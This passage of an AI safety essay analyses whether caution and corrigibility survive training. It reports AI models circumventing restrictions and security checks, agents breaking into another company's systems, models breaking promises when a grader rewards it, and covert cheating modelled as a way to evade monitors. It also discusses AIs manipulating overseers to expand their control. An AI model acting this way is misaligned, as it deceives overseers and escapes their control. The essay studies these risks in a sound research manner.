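These were tiny systems in environments designed to reveal the problem, but developers of large models also select between versions. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) gives the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Choosing once among 27 versions is fairly weak selection, because it can make a trait at most 27 times as likely as it was in each version. A trait with a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each version would still have less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in the chosen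 one. Repeated selection is much stronger. A company that trained every version with MONA, but kept whichever got the best results on month-long projects, could gradually bring back the multi-step hacks that MONA was supposed to prevent.

### Rules as obstacles

A cautious agent should treat a prohibition as evidence of what people want. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues from an analysis of incentives that reward can instead teach the agent to treat the prohibition as just another difficulty in the task. Baum considers an agent that is rewarded for completing a mission and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

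Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for succeeding and a penalty of 20 for being caught breaking a rule. It succeeds 40% of the time if it obeys the rule, for an average of 4, and 90% of the time if it breaks it. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, breaking the rule yields an average of 9 − 6 = 3, so the agent does better by obeying. If further training makes the agent better at avoiding the monitor, and the monitor then catches only 10% of violations, breaking the rule yields 9 − 2 = 7. The extra training has made the agent less safe, even though the rule, the penalty and the monitor haven't changed.

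Separate training in good behaviour may not solve this. Baum points out that an agent that can tell this training from task training could learn to respect rules only during the behaviour training. It might explain a safety rule perfectly when asked but ignore it during a mission.

In Hochberg's mathematical model, the agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly, or stop and report that the task is impossible. Suppose a completed task earns a reward of 1. Honest work lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3, open cheating by 0.05 and covert cheating by 0.1. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of covert cheating, and the agent gets no reward when it is caught. Developers give a reward of 0.8 for a report that a task is impossible, but they check half the reports and give nothing for those they find to be false.

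| Action | Average payoff if the task is solvable | Average payoff if the task is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.7 | 0 |
| Cheat openly | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheat covertly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Report that the task is impossible | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If developers don't reward reports, an agent that can tell which tasks are solvable does best by working honestly on those and cheating covertly on impossible ones. When it can't tell, covert cheating has the higher expected reward if the agent estimates more than about a 14% chance that the task is impossible. The penalty alone would stop covert cheating on impossible tasks only if the monitor caught more than 90% of it. Rewarding reports makes honesty the best choice for both kinds of task.

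The penalty can also seem to work at first, because covert cheating starts out rare. In Hochberg's model, the time covert cheating takes to overtake open cheating is proportional to the logarithm of the initial ratio of open to covert cheating. It takes only twice as long when open cheating starts out a million times as common as when it starts out a thousand times as common.

Reporting an impossible task is a simple form of caution, and in this model it survives training only if it earns more reward than the alternatives. Hochberg writes that OpenAI is expanding its automated graders so that they reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The change is sensible, but the reward has to be large enough to compete with what a model can earn by cheating in ways the graders miss.

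*TAP* (2026) identifies a problem with using larger penalties to get the same effect in GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose seven attempts earn 1 and one attempt breaks a rule. The violation gets a score of about −2.65 whether the penalty is 4 or 400, because a larger penalty also increases the spread.

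When nothing goes wrong, an attempt that checks first scores slightly below one that acts immediately, so training discourages checking. The researchers tried multiplying the negative rewards by 4 and by 8, but even where this reduced violations, the agent didn't check more. Their own method emphasizes the most harmful attempts, which makes it closer to the worst-case rule of Cohen and Hutter's agent than to ordinary averaging.

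### Why Hubinger worries most about long tasks

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers three ways that a model could acquire bad aims. At the beginning of 2024 he had estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem:

- 5–10% that a model would become misaligned just from learning to predict text, which he has since reduced to 1–5%;
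- 10–15% that reinforcement learning would accidentally select a malign character from the many a model can imitate;
- 20–25% that enough training on results in long, real-world tasks would produce misaligned agents.

Hubinger still considers long tasks the most worrying. Companies have a strong financial incentive to train AI for jobs such as running a business, where gathering resources and influence improves the results. He thinks enough of this training would produce agents that consistently pursue long-term goals. Most of these agents would have reason to fake good behaviour so that their goals survived until deployment. Once an agent succeeded at this, rewards based on results would no longer put any pressure on its goals, however bad they were.

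In 2025 Hubinger thought developers had barely started this kind of training, so the good behaviour of existing models was little reassurance. His argument also supports short-sighted training, which would remove the source of the pressure. Short-sighted training would do less about a malign character that the model had already learned to imitate, since an agent can gain immediate approval while imitating almost any character.

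The length of a task is only a rough guide to the danger Hubinger describes. A model might spend weeks on a proof and have little reason to influence people, while a much shorter negotiation could reward manipulation.

### Long-running models in practice

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model built to work autonomously for very long periods behaved when OpenAI gave staff limited access to it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but a public benchmark's instructions asked for them to go elsewhere. The model got around a restriction and published them. In another case, it worked around a security check and openly explained that it was doing so.

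OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that follows a task from start to finish and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

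The earlier models belong in the last row of the first table. They stopped at restrictions, apparently because they gave up easily and couldn't find a way around them, and a more persistent model no longer stopped. This is good evidence against relying on caution that comes from limited ability, but weaker evidence of long-term aims. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. So at least some of the trouble seems to have come from forgetting.

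Tasks that look impossible may also make an AI more likely to work around restrictions, as Hochberg's model predicts. Hochberg describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into another company's computer systems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. He adds that OpenAI and other developers have since disclosed similar incidents, but that the July incident doesn't show that training had taught the agents to hide anything.

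We can't tell from incidents how much of the behaviour training caused, because there is no comparison group. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares models before and after training on tasks. On one task, training increased the amount of genuine work, but the model also used certain resources without permission far more often. On a repair task, the model's reported score rose almost to the maximum while its actual repairs got worse. Some violations appeared on tasks where the original model had committed none in the recorded attempts.

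This is better evidence that training can weaken restraint. In all these cases, though, developers were training models to complete tasks, often long ones. The results show that caution doesn't develop by itself, but not how well it would last in a system trained to be myopic or conservative.

### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

A model can also behave well only because it expects good behaviour to earn reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They tested how far the model followed its grader, the automated process that scores its work, when the grader's scoring conflicted with what the developer wanted.

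Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on invented documents, because telling the model directly what the grader rewarded might have made it suspect it was being tested. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task.

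In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a version of the model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time after seeing documents that said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after seeing documents that said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, and the early version broke its promise more often before seeing documents than after. The clearest change during training was therefore in how much the model's honesty depended on what the grader was said to reward. A test about falsifying reports showed the same pattern.

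This is the clearest measurement here of a gap between what developers intend and what a model aims for, but it provides little evidence about how far ahead the model looks. The test doesn't distinguish a myopic model, which cares only about its current score, from a non-myopic one that wants a good score so that nobody will modify it. The myopic model would be less likely to plan a takeover, but people still couldn't count on it to keep a promise once it thought nobody was grading honesty.

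The effect may also occur only with certain kinds of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the grader helps on many different tasks. That might explain the different results, though nobody has tested it on these two models.

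Reward hacking doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming seriously misaligned in other ways.

### Training caution deliberately

Some evidence suggests that developers can train better dispositions that carry over to new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic situations designed to bring out traits including risk awareness and corrigibility. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside their training, and the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. This result is more relevant to restrained designs than any of the incidents. But a model that tries to please its grader might also do well on such tests, and the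 result doesn't show whether the traits would survive later training on long, profitable tasks.

Another approach limits what a model can learn from its own cheating. Byrnes suggests that human compassion lasts partly because people learn it in the presence of others and don't unlearn it when others are absent. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a similar logic. When a monitor detects a hack, training can change only a designated set of the network's parameters, which the researchers remove afterwards. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented hacks the monitors missed as well as ones they caught, and the models still learned the task.

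The latest commercial models may also be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But Hochberg's model predicts fewer detected cases both when cheating stops and when it becomes harder to see. He recommends comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the independent monitor finds much more cheating, the penalty has probably taught the model to hide it.

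### An experiment that would test restraint

Researchers could test whether restraint survives by training copies of one capable model on the same long tasks. Some copies would get ordinary rewards for the final result. Others would learn from step-by-step approval, as in MONA, or from an objective that penalized harmful attempts more heavily and rewarded asking or stopping. They would need to compare copies that did the work about equally well, since a weak agent can look cautious just because it can't find a way around a restriction.

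They would then give the copies unfamiliar tasks that, like Xu and Hubinger's button, offered a choice between a small gain now and a larger one beyond the training limit. They could use invented documents to teach some copies that patience would be rewarded later and others that it wouldn't, without changing what the current grader approved of. An agent with short-sighted aims should choose the immediate gain in both cases. If its choice changed, its aims would extend beyond the period covered by its training signal. For conservatism, the tests would include unfamiliar situations in which asking for help reduced the agent's reward, and prohibitions it could gain by evading. A monitor that had not been used in training would watch the agent during these tests.

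The researchers should also repeat the tests after several rounds of keeping the versions with the best long-term results, as Krueger and colleagues did with their small agents. In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It might show whether any increase in patience came from the rewards within each run or the selection between runs.

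Such an experiment would go well beyond the MONA tests, which used only the kinds of task the agents had trained on. It could still fail to detect the waiting agent, which might recognise the test and take the immediate gain to hide its patience. Some of the choices would therefore have to come up during ordinary work, where the agent could not tell it was being tested.

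## Can human control be protected without knowing human values?

Even if developers found a way to make restraint survive training, they would still have to decide what the AI should refrain from doing. Control-preserving designs are attractive partly because they seem to let people put off the question of what they value. Stuart Armstrong doubts that anyone can put it off, because he thinks a system can't tell a harmless side effect from a harmful one, or information from manipulation, unless it already knows much of what people care about.

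Armstrong made this argument in 2021 about a test case of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without wrecking the world. He argued that the AI would need human values to do this safely, so people couldn't use the task to show that an AI is safe in general before teaching it their values. A powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world, and which effects count as large or dangerous depends on what people care about. If an AI measured its impact by the mass it had displaced, a slight shift in the planets' orbits over a billion years would count as a far larger impact than the death of everyone on Earth.

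### A surgeon that preserves pain

The AI surgeon in *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* shows the problem on a smaller scale. Suppose patients usually report pain of 6 out of 10 after an operation, and the AI's technique would leave them at 2. A rule against changing anything from its usual level would give the AI a reason to hurt them until their pain returned to 6. The designer could leave pain out of the rule, but then the AI would have no reason to avoid a technique that left patients at 9. Penalising only increases in pain avoids both problems, but it relies on the designer's knowledge that pain is bad, which no formula for measuring change can supply.

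Everything else the operation affects raises the same question. Patients want a shorter hospital stay, don't want a shorter life, and don't care which cupboard the bandages came from. Armstrong wants an AI to learn these preferences by observation. He suggested putting an agent in simulated worlds where humanlike characters eat the sushi they order and don't smash vases too often, so that it could learn which effects are normal. He expected the first agents to be far too conservative, like the surgeon, and wanted to make them gradually less so while keeping the good behaviour.

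He doubts, though, that sticking to normal behaviour is enough for a very capable AI. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* describes an AI that makes a video to persuade someone to do something reasonable, but the video's colours happen to hypnotise that particular viewer. An observer would find nothing odd about the video or the viewer's decision, because the problem is how the video led to the decision.

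### Knowing values without pursuing them

Steven Byrnes agrees that a safe AI has to know a good deal about human values, but he replied to Armstrong that an AI can know them without wanting to promote them. The AI he described wants to do its job, such as making a cup of tea, and rejects any plan that people might find even borderline unacceptable. If it had to choose between letting a runaway trolley kill several people and diverting it to kill one, it would do nothing and leave the decision to its supervisor.

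In Byrnes's sketch, the AI compares each plan with concepts it has learned. It can go ahead only if the plan is less than a 1% match for causing destruction, less than a 1% match for something its supervisor wouldn't like, and so on. If these percentages were accurate probabilities, an AI that carried out 1,000 plans just under the limit would do about ten things its supervisor disliked, so the limit for catastrophes would have to be much stricter.

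Armstrong answered that an AI able to make such judgements would be so close to full alignment that developers might as well align it fully. Byrnes disagrees, arguing that an AI could learn what people generally consider acceptable by watching a lot of YouTube videos. More complicated norms would take more videos, but making the AI want to follow them would take developers no extra work. Giving it all of one person's preferences, including every oddity and unusual case, would be much harder. Mistakes would also do more harm, because the AI would be doing everything it could to promote whatever it had been given.

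This is a good reply to the claim that restraint requires full alignment. Rohin Shah pointed out in the same discussion that even GPT-3 already contained a great deal of information about human values. Byrnes's claim about motivation is less secure, because Baum's agent can explain a safety rule perfectly and still ignore it on a mission, since it lacks the motive to follow it.

Byrnes also has an answer to the hypnotic video. He accepts that an AI trained by people grading its behaviour from outside might learn only to seem helpful. He would rather have the AI judge the whole plan, as it understands it, by its own concept of helpful, norm-following behaviour. An AI that picked the colours for their hypnotic effect would know this was part of the plan, and would reject the plan. A commenter on his proposal objected that if the AI used such tests to search for plans, it would find some that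 passed but violated a standard nobody had stated. The tests might work for filtering ideas that were already sensible, but they can't be used to generate the ideas.

### When doing nothing is also harmful

The design works only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose an AI runs a city's electricity grid, and a failing cable gives it 20 seconds to cut power to one of two districts. One has a hospital with a broken generator, and the other has the pumps that keep a road tunnel from flooding. If the AI does nothing, the whole city loses power, including the hospital and the pumps. Either cut is far more than a 1% match for something the supervisor wouldn't like, so the AI does nothing, which is the worst of the three options. To do better, it would have to weigh the patients against the people in the tunnel, which is the kind of trade-off Armstrong says no powerful AI can avoid.

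Byrnes accepts this and makes people responsible for keeping the AI out of situations where it has to decide quickly and inaction is dangerous. His examples are driving a car and running the electric grid. Narrower systems could do those jobs in the meantime. His position is consistent, but it depends on people knowing in advance where inaction will be dangerous. People probably wouldn't expect a homework tutor to face an emergency, for example, but a student could collapse during a lesson.

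With more time, the AI could ask. Shah compares it to a well-motivated personal assistant, who explains the options and their consequences and lets the employer choose. If the employer's answer would depend on how the question was put, the assistant asks how the employer would like to be asked. Armstrong objects that even knowing when to ask requires some knowledge of values. An AI that wants to move six centimetres to the right shouldn't normally ask first, but it should if there is a cat between it and the wall.

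The cat example shows that an AI needs some knowledge of values, but only enough to suspect that somebody would mind. It can leave people to decide how much the cat matters. The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because an AI that wants to go ahead has a reason to ask in whatever way will get a yes. Byrnes suggests that, instead of writing a question, the AI could choose to press a button that sends its supervisors a record of its internal state. They would examine the record with tools for interpreting the network, then adjust the AI's motives themselves.

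Asking can also fail because people don't understand the choice. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, compares it to asking a dog that has never been abroad whether you should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may be able to show whether it wants dinner or the park first, but that doesn't help with the move. If people understood an AI's options as poorly as the dog understands the move, asking them honestly would do very little to protect them. Byrnes's AI could treat any such plan as unacceptable, but then it would never do anything its supervisors couldn't understand.

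Armstrong agrees with his critics that an AI doesn't need to know all human values in advance, as long as it starts with enough basic assumptions to work out the rest when it needs to. They disagree about how much is enough. One commenter argued that a well-meaning human could help an alien, making some mistakes but probably no catastrophic ones. Armstrong thought she would just read human meanings into the alien's behaviour. The commenter replied that she should start by learning how the alien thinks and be very conservative until she had. An AI trained on a vast amount of human writing seems better placed to understand humans than she would be to understand the alien.

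### What it means to be in control

Designers could try to avoid the argument about side effects by defining human control and telling the AI to preserve it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who warn about losing control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must be plausibly attainable but not certain to come about anyway.

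People can be in control in this sense without controlling any AI. They can also control their machines and still not get what they want, just as a farmer can have a great harvest but no meal because he can't cook. Chin and colleagues list four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. And the goals of the system's parts must fit together well enough to serve its main goal.

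People can therefore lose control gradually, at one level before another. A council might lose control of its bus timetables but keep control of its transport policy. Some of the failures that Chin and colleagues describe are undramatic, such as indicators that lag behind events, actions that come at the wrong time, or people who keep pursuing a goal because they have lost the ability to change it. People can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption can be enough, and AI far below superintelligence can cause that disruption.

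### An adviser that always gets approval

Suppose a city council lets an AI run 10% of its services without human checks. Every three months, the AI proposes to run more. The council will approve an increase of up to 3 percentage points over the share it is used to, and it gets used to each new share after three months of favourable briefings. After twenty proposals, the AI has never disobeyed an instruction and its off switch still works, but it runs 70% of the city's services. The original council would have rejected anything above 13%.

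| Requirement for control | What the council still has | What it may have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | A vote on every proposal | Ideas that didn't come from the AI's briefings |
| Sensing, deciding and acting | Regular reports, and the power to reject a plan | Any source of information besides the AI |
| Capacity to cope with problems | An off switch | Staff who could run the services without the AI |
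| Goals that fit together | Targets that it approved | A connection between the targets and what residents need |

This list would help an auditor check for independent information and spare staff without settling any question about values. An off switch does little to keep people in control if they are afraid to use it.

The definition is less helpful with the council's aims. Taken literally, it implies that the council has been in control all along, because it set a goal every three months and achieved it. If the council still wants residents to be well served but services have got worse, Chin and colleagues can say that its lower-level goals no longer serve its higher ones. But if the AI has also changed the council's highest aims, there are no higher goals to compare those with. Turner's non-obstruction condition would help only if somebody had already chosen which goals to protect.

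People can also change their minds for good reasons. Three councils could have identical voting records for different reasons. In the first, services improved and the briefings reported this accurately. In the second, the briefings concealed failures. In the third, every statement was true, but the AI chose the facts, timing and tone that it predicted would win the vote. Most people would call the first case learning and the second deception, but they would probably disagree about the third, since human advisers often do the same. Telling these cases apart requires a view about which kinds of influence respect a person's judgement, which a list of approved decisions can't provide. Armstrong's objection therefore applies to control as well as to side effects.

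This limits any design that relies on human approval. A MONA agent can still gain by making its current step look good, and BoMAI can still mislead the operator in its sealed room. A mentor or supervisor can only protect people to the extent that their own judgement is free from the AI's manipulation.

Designers could instead remove any reason the AI has to influence people, without having to define manipulation. An agent using lonely causal decision theory treats the council's vote as fixed, so it gains nothing from a persuasive tone. This is the best case for protecting control without knowing human values. But such an agent also has no reason to inform people, so it would make a poor adviser. It could also change people's minds by accident, much as myopically trained recommenders changed users' interests in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed.

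Wei Dai, who took part in the 2021 discussion, worried about influence from other people's AIs. Suppose a friend sends you a new moral argument that bears on a decision you are about to make, and your own AI can't tell whether a hostile AI has manipulated your friend. If AIs can't distinguish sincere philosophy from philosophy optimised to persuade, incautious people will be misled by such messages, while cautious people will cut themselves off from each other's ideas. Shah suggested that the AI could warn you that the message was one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai replied that the counterarguments might be just as misleading.

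Shah didn't think this was a major risk. Using figures he called "very fake", he accepted a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that AI persuasion would cause an existential catastrophe, if the risk from AI with the wrong intentions was 10%. Dai thought the risk from wrong intentions was only one to five times as large as the risk from persuasion. If Dai's estimate is right, much of the danger would remain even with an AI that obeys and asks politely.

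### Deference as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks designers run into these problems because they treat corrigibility as a limit on some other goal. In 2024 he proposed making it the only goal, a strategy he calls corrigibility as a singular target (CAST). The agent would see itself as a tool that might be flawed, and would want only to keep its principal able to find and fix the flaws. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that any other aim, such as curing cancer, gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown, and that even aims people share would become distorted as an AI improved itself.

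Caution is supposed to follow from this goal without a separate rule. An agent whose goal is to let people correct it has a reason to choose actions that they can see, understand and reverse. Before bringing you coffee, it confirms what kind you want and checks that the cup won't burn you and that nobody will mind if it moves the coffee. Harms believes that obedience, transparency, low impact and a willingness to be shut down all come from the same simple idea. He argues that a simple target should be easier to hit in training than all of human values, and he adds a version of Christiano's claim that a nearly corrigible AI will help people correct it.

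If he is right, the AI needs very little built-in knowledge of values, because the principal supplies the judgement. Armstrong's cat example is still something of a problem, since the agent can't tell whether anyone will mind about the coffee without knowing what people mind. But Byrnes suggests it can learn this like any other fact. A more serious difficulty is that the agent has to know what counts as empowering its principal rather than steering him.

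Harms tried to answer this with mathematics. Roughly, his measure says that a principal has power if the world turns out better by his own standards when he acts on his own values than when he acts on different ones:

power = E[v(outcome if he acts on v) − v(outcome if he acts on v′)],

where v and v′ are two sets of values that he might have. The formula contains no list of good outcomes. Harms thought the measure handled the shutdown-button problem better than any solution he had seen, though he already doubted that it captured what he meant by corrigibility.

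He later added a note that the formalism had failed catastrophically. The minus sign causes the problem. In a simplified example, the principal might want either a garden or a workshop on a plot of land, and would value the one he wants at 10 and the other at 4. An AI that builds what he asks for gives him a power of 10 − 4 = 6. A second AI also builds what he asks for, but it poisons every garden in the world whenever he asks for a workshop, and burns down every other workshop whenever he asks for a garden. If he wants a garden and asks for one, he still gets one worth 10. If he asked for a workshop instead, the result would be worth, say, −100 to him, because he actually wants a garden. His power is now 10 − (−100) = 110, so the harmful AI scores higher.

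A possible fix is to compare the 10 with the better of the ruined alternative and what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. If doing nothing is worth 4, the score stays at 6 no matter how much the AI destroys. But the AI could still raise the score by gathering enormous resources and handing them to its principal, and most people wouldn't call an assistant that does this cautious.

The failure weakens the claim that corrigibility is simple, because its leading advocate has not yet managed to write it down. It doesn't refute the informal idea, since people can recognise many things they can't define. Hudson's transformation works in theory for almost any goal, which counts against Harms's view that other goals must undermine corrigibility.

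Harms seems to admire that work. At the time of the interview, almost nobody had tested CAST in practice, and he called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said slowing AI development would be much wiser. By September 2026, when he published *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026), he had found about two dozen researchers to reward for recent work on corrigibility. He gave Hudson $14,000 for what he considered perhaps the clearest advance, though he thought none of the past year's publications was a huge leap.

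Shutdown is a much easier goal to define than empowerment. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers could train it by reinforcement learning, and that it would act as a tripwire, since an AI that had acquired dangerous abilities would use them to turn itself off. The standard objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson think they can overcome this objection, but even a goal with no human values in it still raises the question of manipulation. Harms points out that similar agents, such as Sleepy-Bot, a machine whose only goal is to deactivate itself, also tend to be useless.

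### An agent with nobody to obey

An AI that only defers needs someone to defer to. In Harms's original proposal, an agent that saw its principal die would finish any order it was already carrying out, try to leave a note explaining that it no longer had a principal, and shut down. If the principal had named a successor, the agent would obey the successor instead. It would also shut down if the principal went missing for a long time.

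Harms changed his mind in November 2026, in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (Harms, 2026). He now thinks the agent should become passive, meaning it stops acting on the world but keeps watching and thinking. His basic reason is that the agent might be wrong. If the principal is alive after all, the principal can more easily correct an agent that is still listening than one that has switched itself off. Harms applies the same reasoning to a new agent that concludes on startup that its designers left some important part of corrigibility undefined.

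Passivity seems better when the agent is wrong about a fact, such as whether someone has died. The undefined case is harder, because the fault may be in the part of the agent that decides whom to listen to and what counts as acting. An impostor could persuade a listening agent that he was the new principal. If the agent had shut down instead, someone would have to restart it and could inspect it first. Harms's new view is therefore more convincing for an agent whose corrigibility people have already tested than for one that has just reported a defect in it.

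Neither response helps when there is no time to wait. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) collects situations in which deference fails because the chain of command is slow or unclear, because someone has compromised the people in authority, or because their orders conflict with their real goals. In one, a general orders an AI that commands an autonomous army corps to seize the US Capitol. He produces a genuine memo from the government's legal office, but the AI finds the memo's reasoning unsound. If the AI became passive, it would stop a coup. But if a legitimate government had given the order to put down a coup, and the AI had doubted it for similar reasons, becoming passive would help the plotters. Inaction isn't neutral in either case, and the AI can't tell which case it is in without judging who has legitimate authority.

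### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The answer depends largely on whether people with different values agree about what manipulation is. Researchers could test this by asking people to judge many pairs of short cases in which an AI influences someone by the same method but with opposite results. For example, an AI might use a frightening story to persuade one person to get vaccinated and another to refuse. If people call the story manipulative only when they dislike the result, a system would have to know their values to avoid manipulating them, as Armstrong argues. If supporters and opponents of vaccination give the same answer in both versions, developers could teach a system the concept without taking a side.

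The answer may depend on the method of influence. Suppose pairs of people with opposing values agreed on 98% of cases involving lies and threats, but only 60% of cases involving emotional appeals. Two people who answered yes or no by tossing a coin would agree half the time, so 60% agreement would mean there was hardly any shared concept to learn. Developers could then forbid lies and threats, and have the AI disclose emotional appeals or ask before using them.

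Byrnes's claim about motivation could be tested separately. Developers could train copies of one model to follow rulebooks of increasing complexity, after making sure that all the copies understood their rulebooks equally well. On his view, each copy should need about the same amount of training to follow its rules. If the amount rose steeply with the complexity of the rules, Armstrong would be right that restraint is nearly as hard to achieve as full alignment.

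Agreement on ordinary cases wouldn't be enough. A slightly wrong concept of manipulation, like the slightly wrong concept of honesty that Carlsmith describes, might be harmless if the difference never came up. But an AI that was trying hard to persuade people would tend to use the methods its concept wrongly allowed. A realistic test would therefore let an AI change people's minds on some harmless question by any method it didn't classify as manipulation. The researchers would then tell those people exactly what the AI had done and ask whether it was acceptable. They should also ask people who had never talked to the AI, in case it had changed its listeners' standards.

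## What restraint costs, and who holds the control

Even if restraint survived training and designers agreed on what it should protect, developers would still have to choose restrained systems over ones that do more. They would also have to decide who controls them, since an AI that reliably accepts control is as useful to a tyrant as to anyone else.

### Which tasks suffer

Restrained designs can slow an agent after deployment or require effort during training. An agent that asks a mentor loses time whenever it waits for an answer. MONA's overseers do their work during training, and the finished agent can run without stopping to ask.

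Waiting for human answers matters more as AI gets faster. Suppose an agent can do in one hour a job that would take a person eight, but has to ask three questions. If someone answers each question in two minutes, the job takes 66 minutes. If the supervisor is busy and each answer takes two hours, the job takes seven hours, and the agent loses most of its advantage over a person. With the same delays, an agent ten times as fast would still need more than six hours.

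The cost also depends on the kind of work.

| Task | Likely cost of restraint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem that a computer can check | Small | The agent can search without affecting anyone, and a wrong proof does no harm |
| Ordinary programming | Small to moderate | Most steps are familiar, and a reviewer can follow them |
| Research lasting months | Moderate to large | The best next step may look pointless to an overseer |
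| Finding the first cure for a disease | Large for a pessimistic agent | Nothing like it has happened before, so the agent may leave the decisive step to its mentor |
| Stopping a fast cyberattack | Large | The agent can't wait for an answer |

A short horizon might even improve performance in one kind of system. Hubinger considered a model that learns to predict what a person would say after consulting the model itself. A far-sighted version could learn to give the person blank answers, because someone who gets no help is easier to predict. A myopic version would answer each question as well as it could.

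Developers already rely on agents for long stretches of work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding for running models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. Requiring a person to approve every step would be very expensive for such a company.

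But people still do much of the judging. OpenAI says its staff set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The nonprofit METR, which tests what AI models can do, thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though METR (2026) found it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's work, none met its standard for an employee.

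METR found the same divide in a wider set of tests, published in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check, but did worse on work that took judgement. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

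Training on final results has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them, so replacing results with an overseer's approval, as short-sighted training does, would probably reduce performance most in those fields. Training on results has much less to offer when nobody will know for years whether a research direction was a good one, and an expert's opinion may then be the best signal available. Restraint could therefore reduce performance least on the kind of work that models currently do worst, though nobody has measured this.

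### Competing with unrestrained AI

Wei Dai has asked how a restrained AI could keep up with its rivals. Suppose your AI pursues what you can see is useful, while other people's AIs use a superhuman understanding of which steps now will help later. You might not recognise a valuable resource until the others had taken it. You might also lose control without noticing, if an argument you read online changed your mind. Dai added that AIs may be able to coordinate with each other easily, which could put a cautious one at a further disadvantage.

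Byrnes asks how a company with a cautious AI would stop another company from releasing a reckless one, even if the two AIs were equally capable. He looked for a self-contained engineering problem that an AI could solve safely and that would end the danger within months, but couldn't find one. An AI able to survive a rogue AI's attack and strike back would probably have to run on most of the world's computers and defend them without human help, so few people would consider it restrained.

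Byrnes also sees a dilemma for any approach that relies on people approving an AI's plans. People who carry out only the plans they understand may reject the good ones, but approving plans they don't understand doesn't protect them. He thinks companies would give up trillions of dollars by insisting on these checks, because so much of the value of advanced AI would come from letting it act alone.

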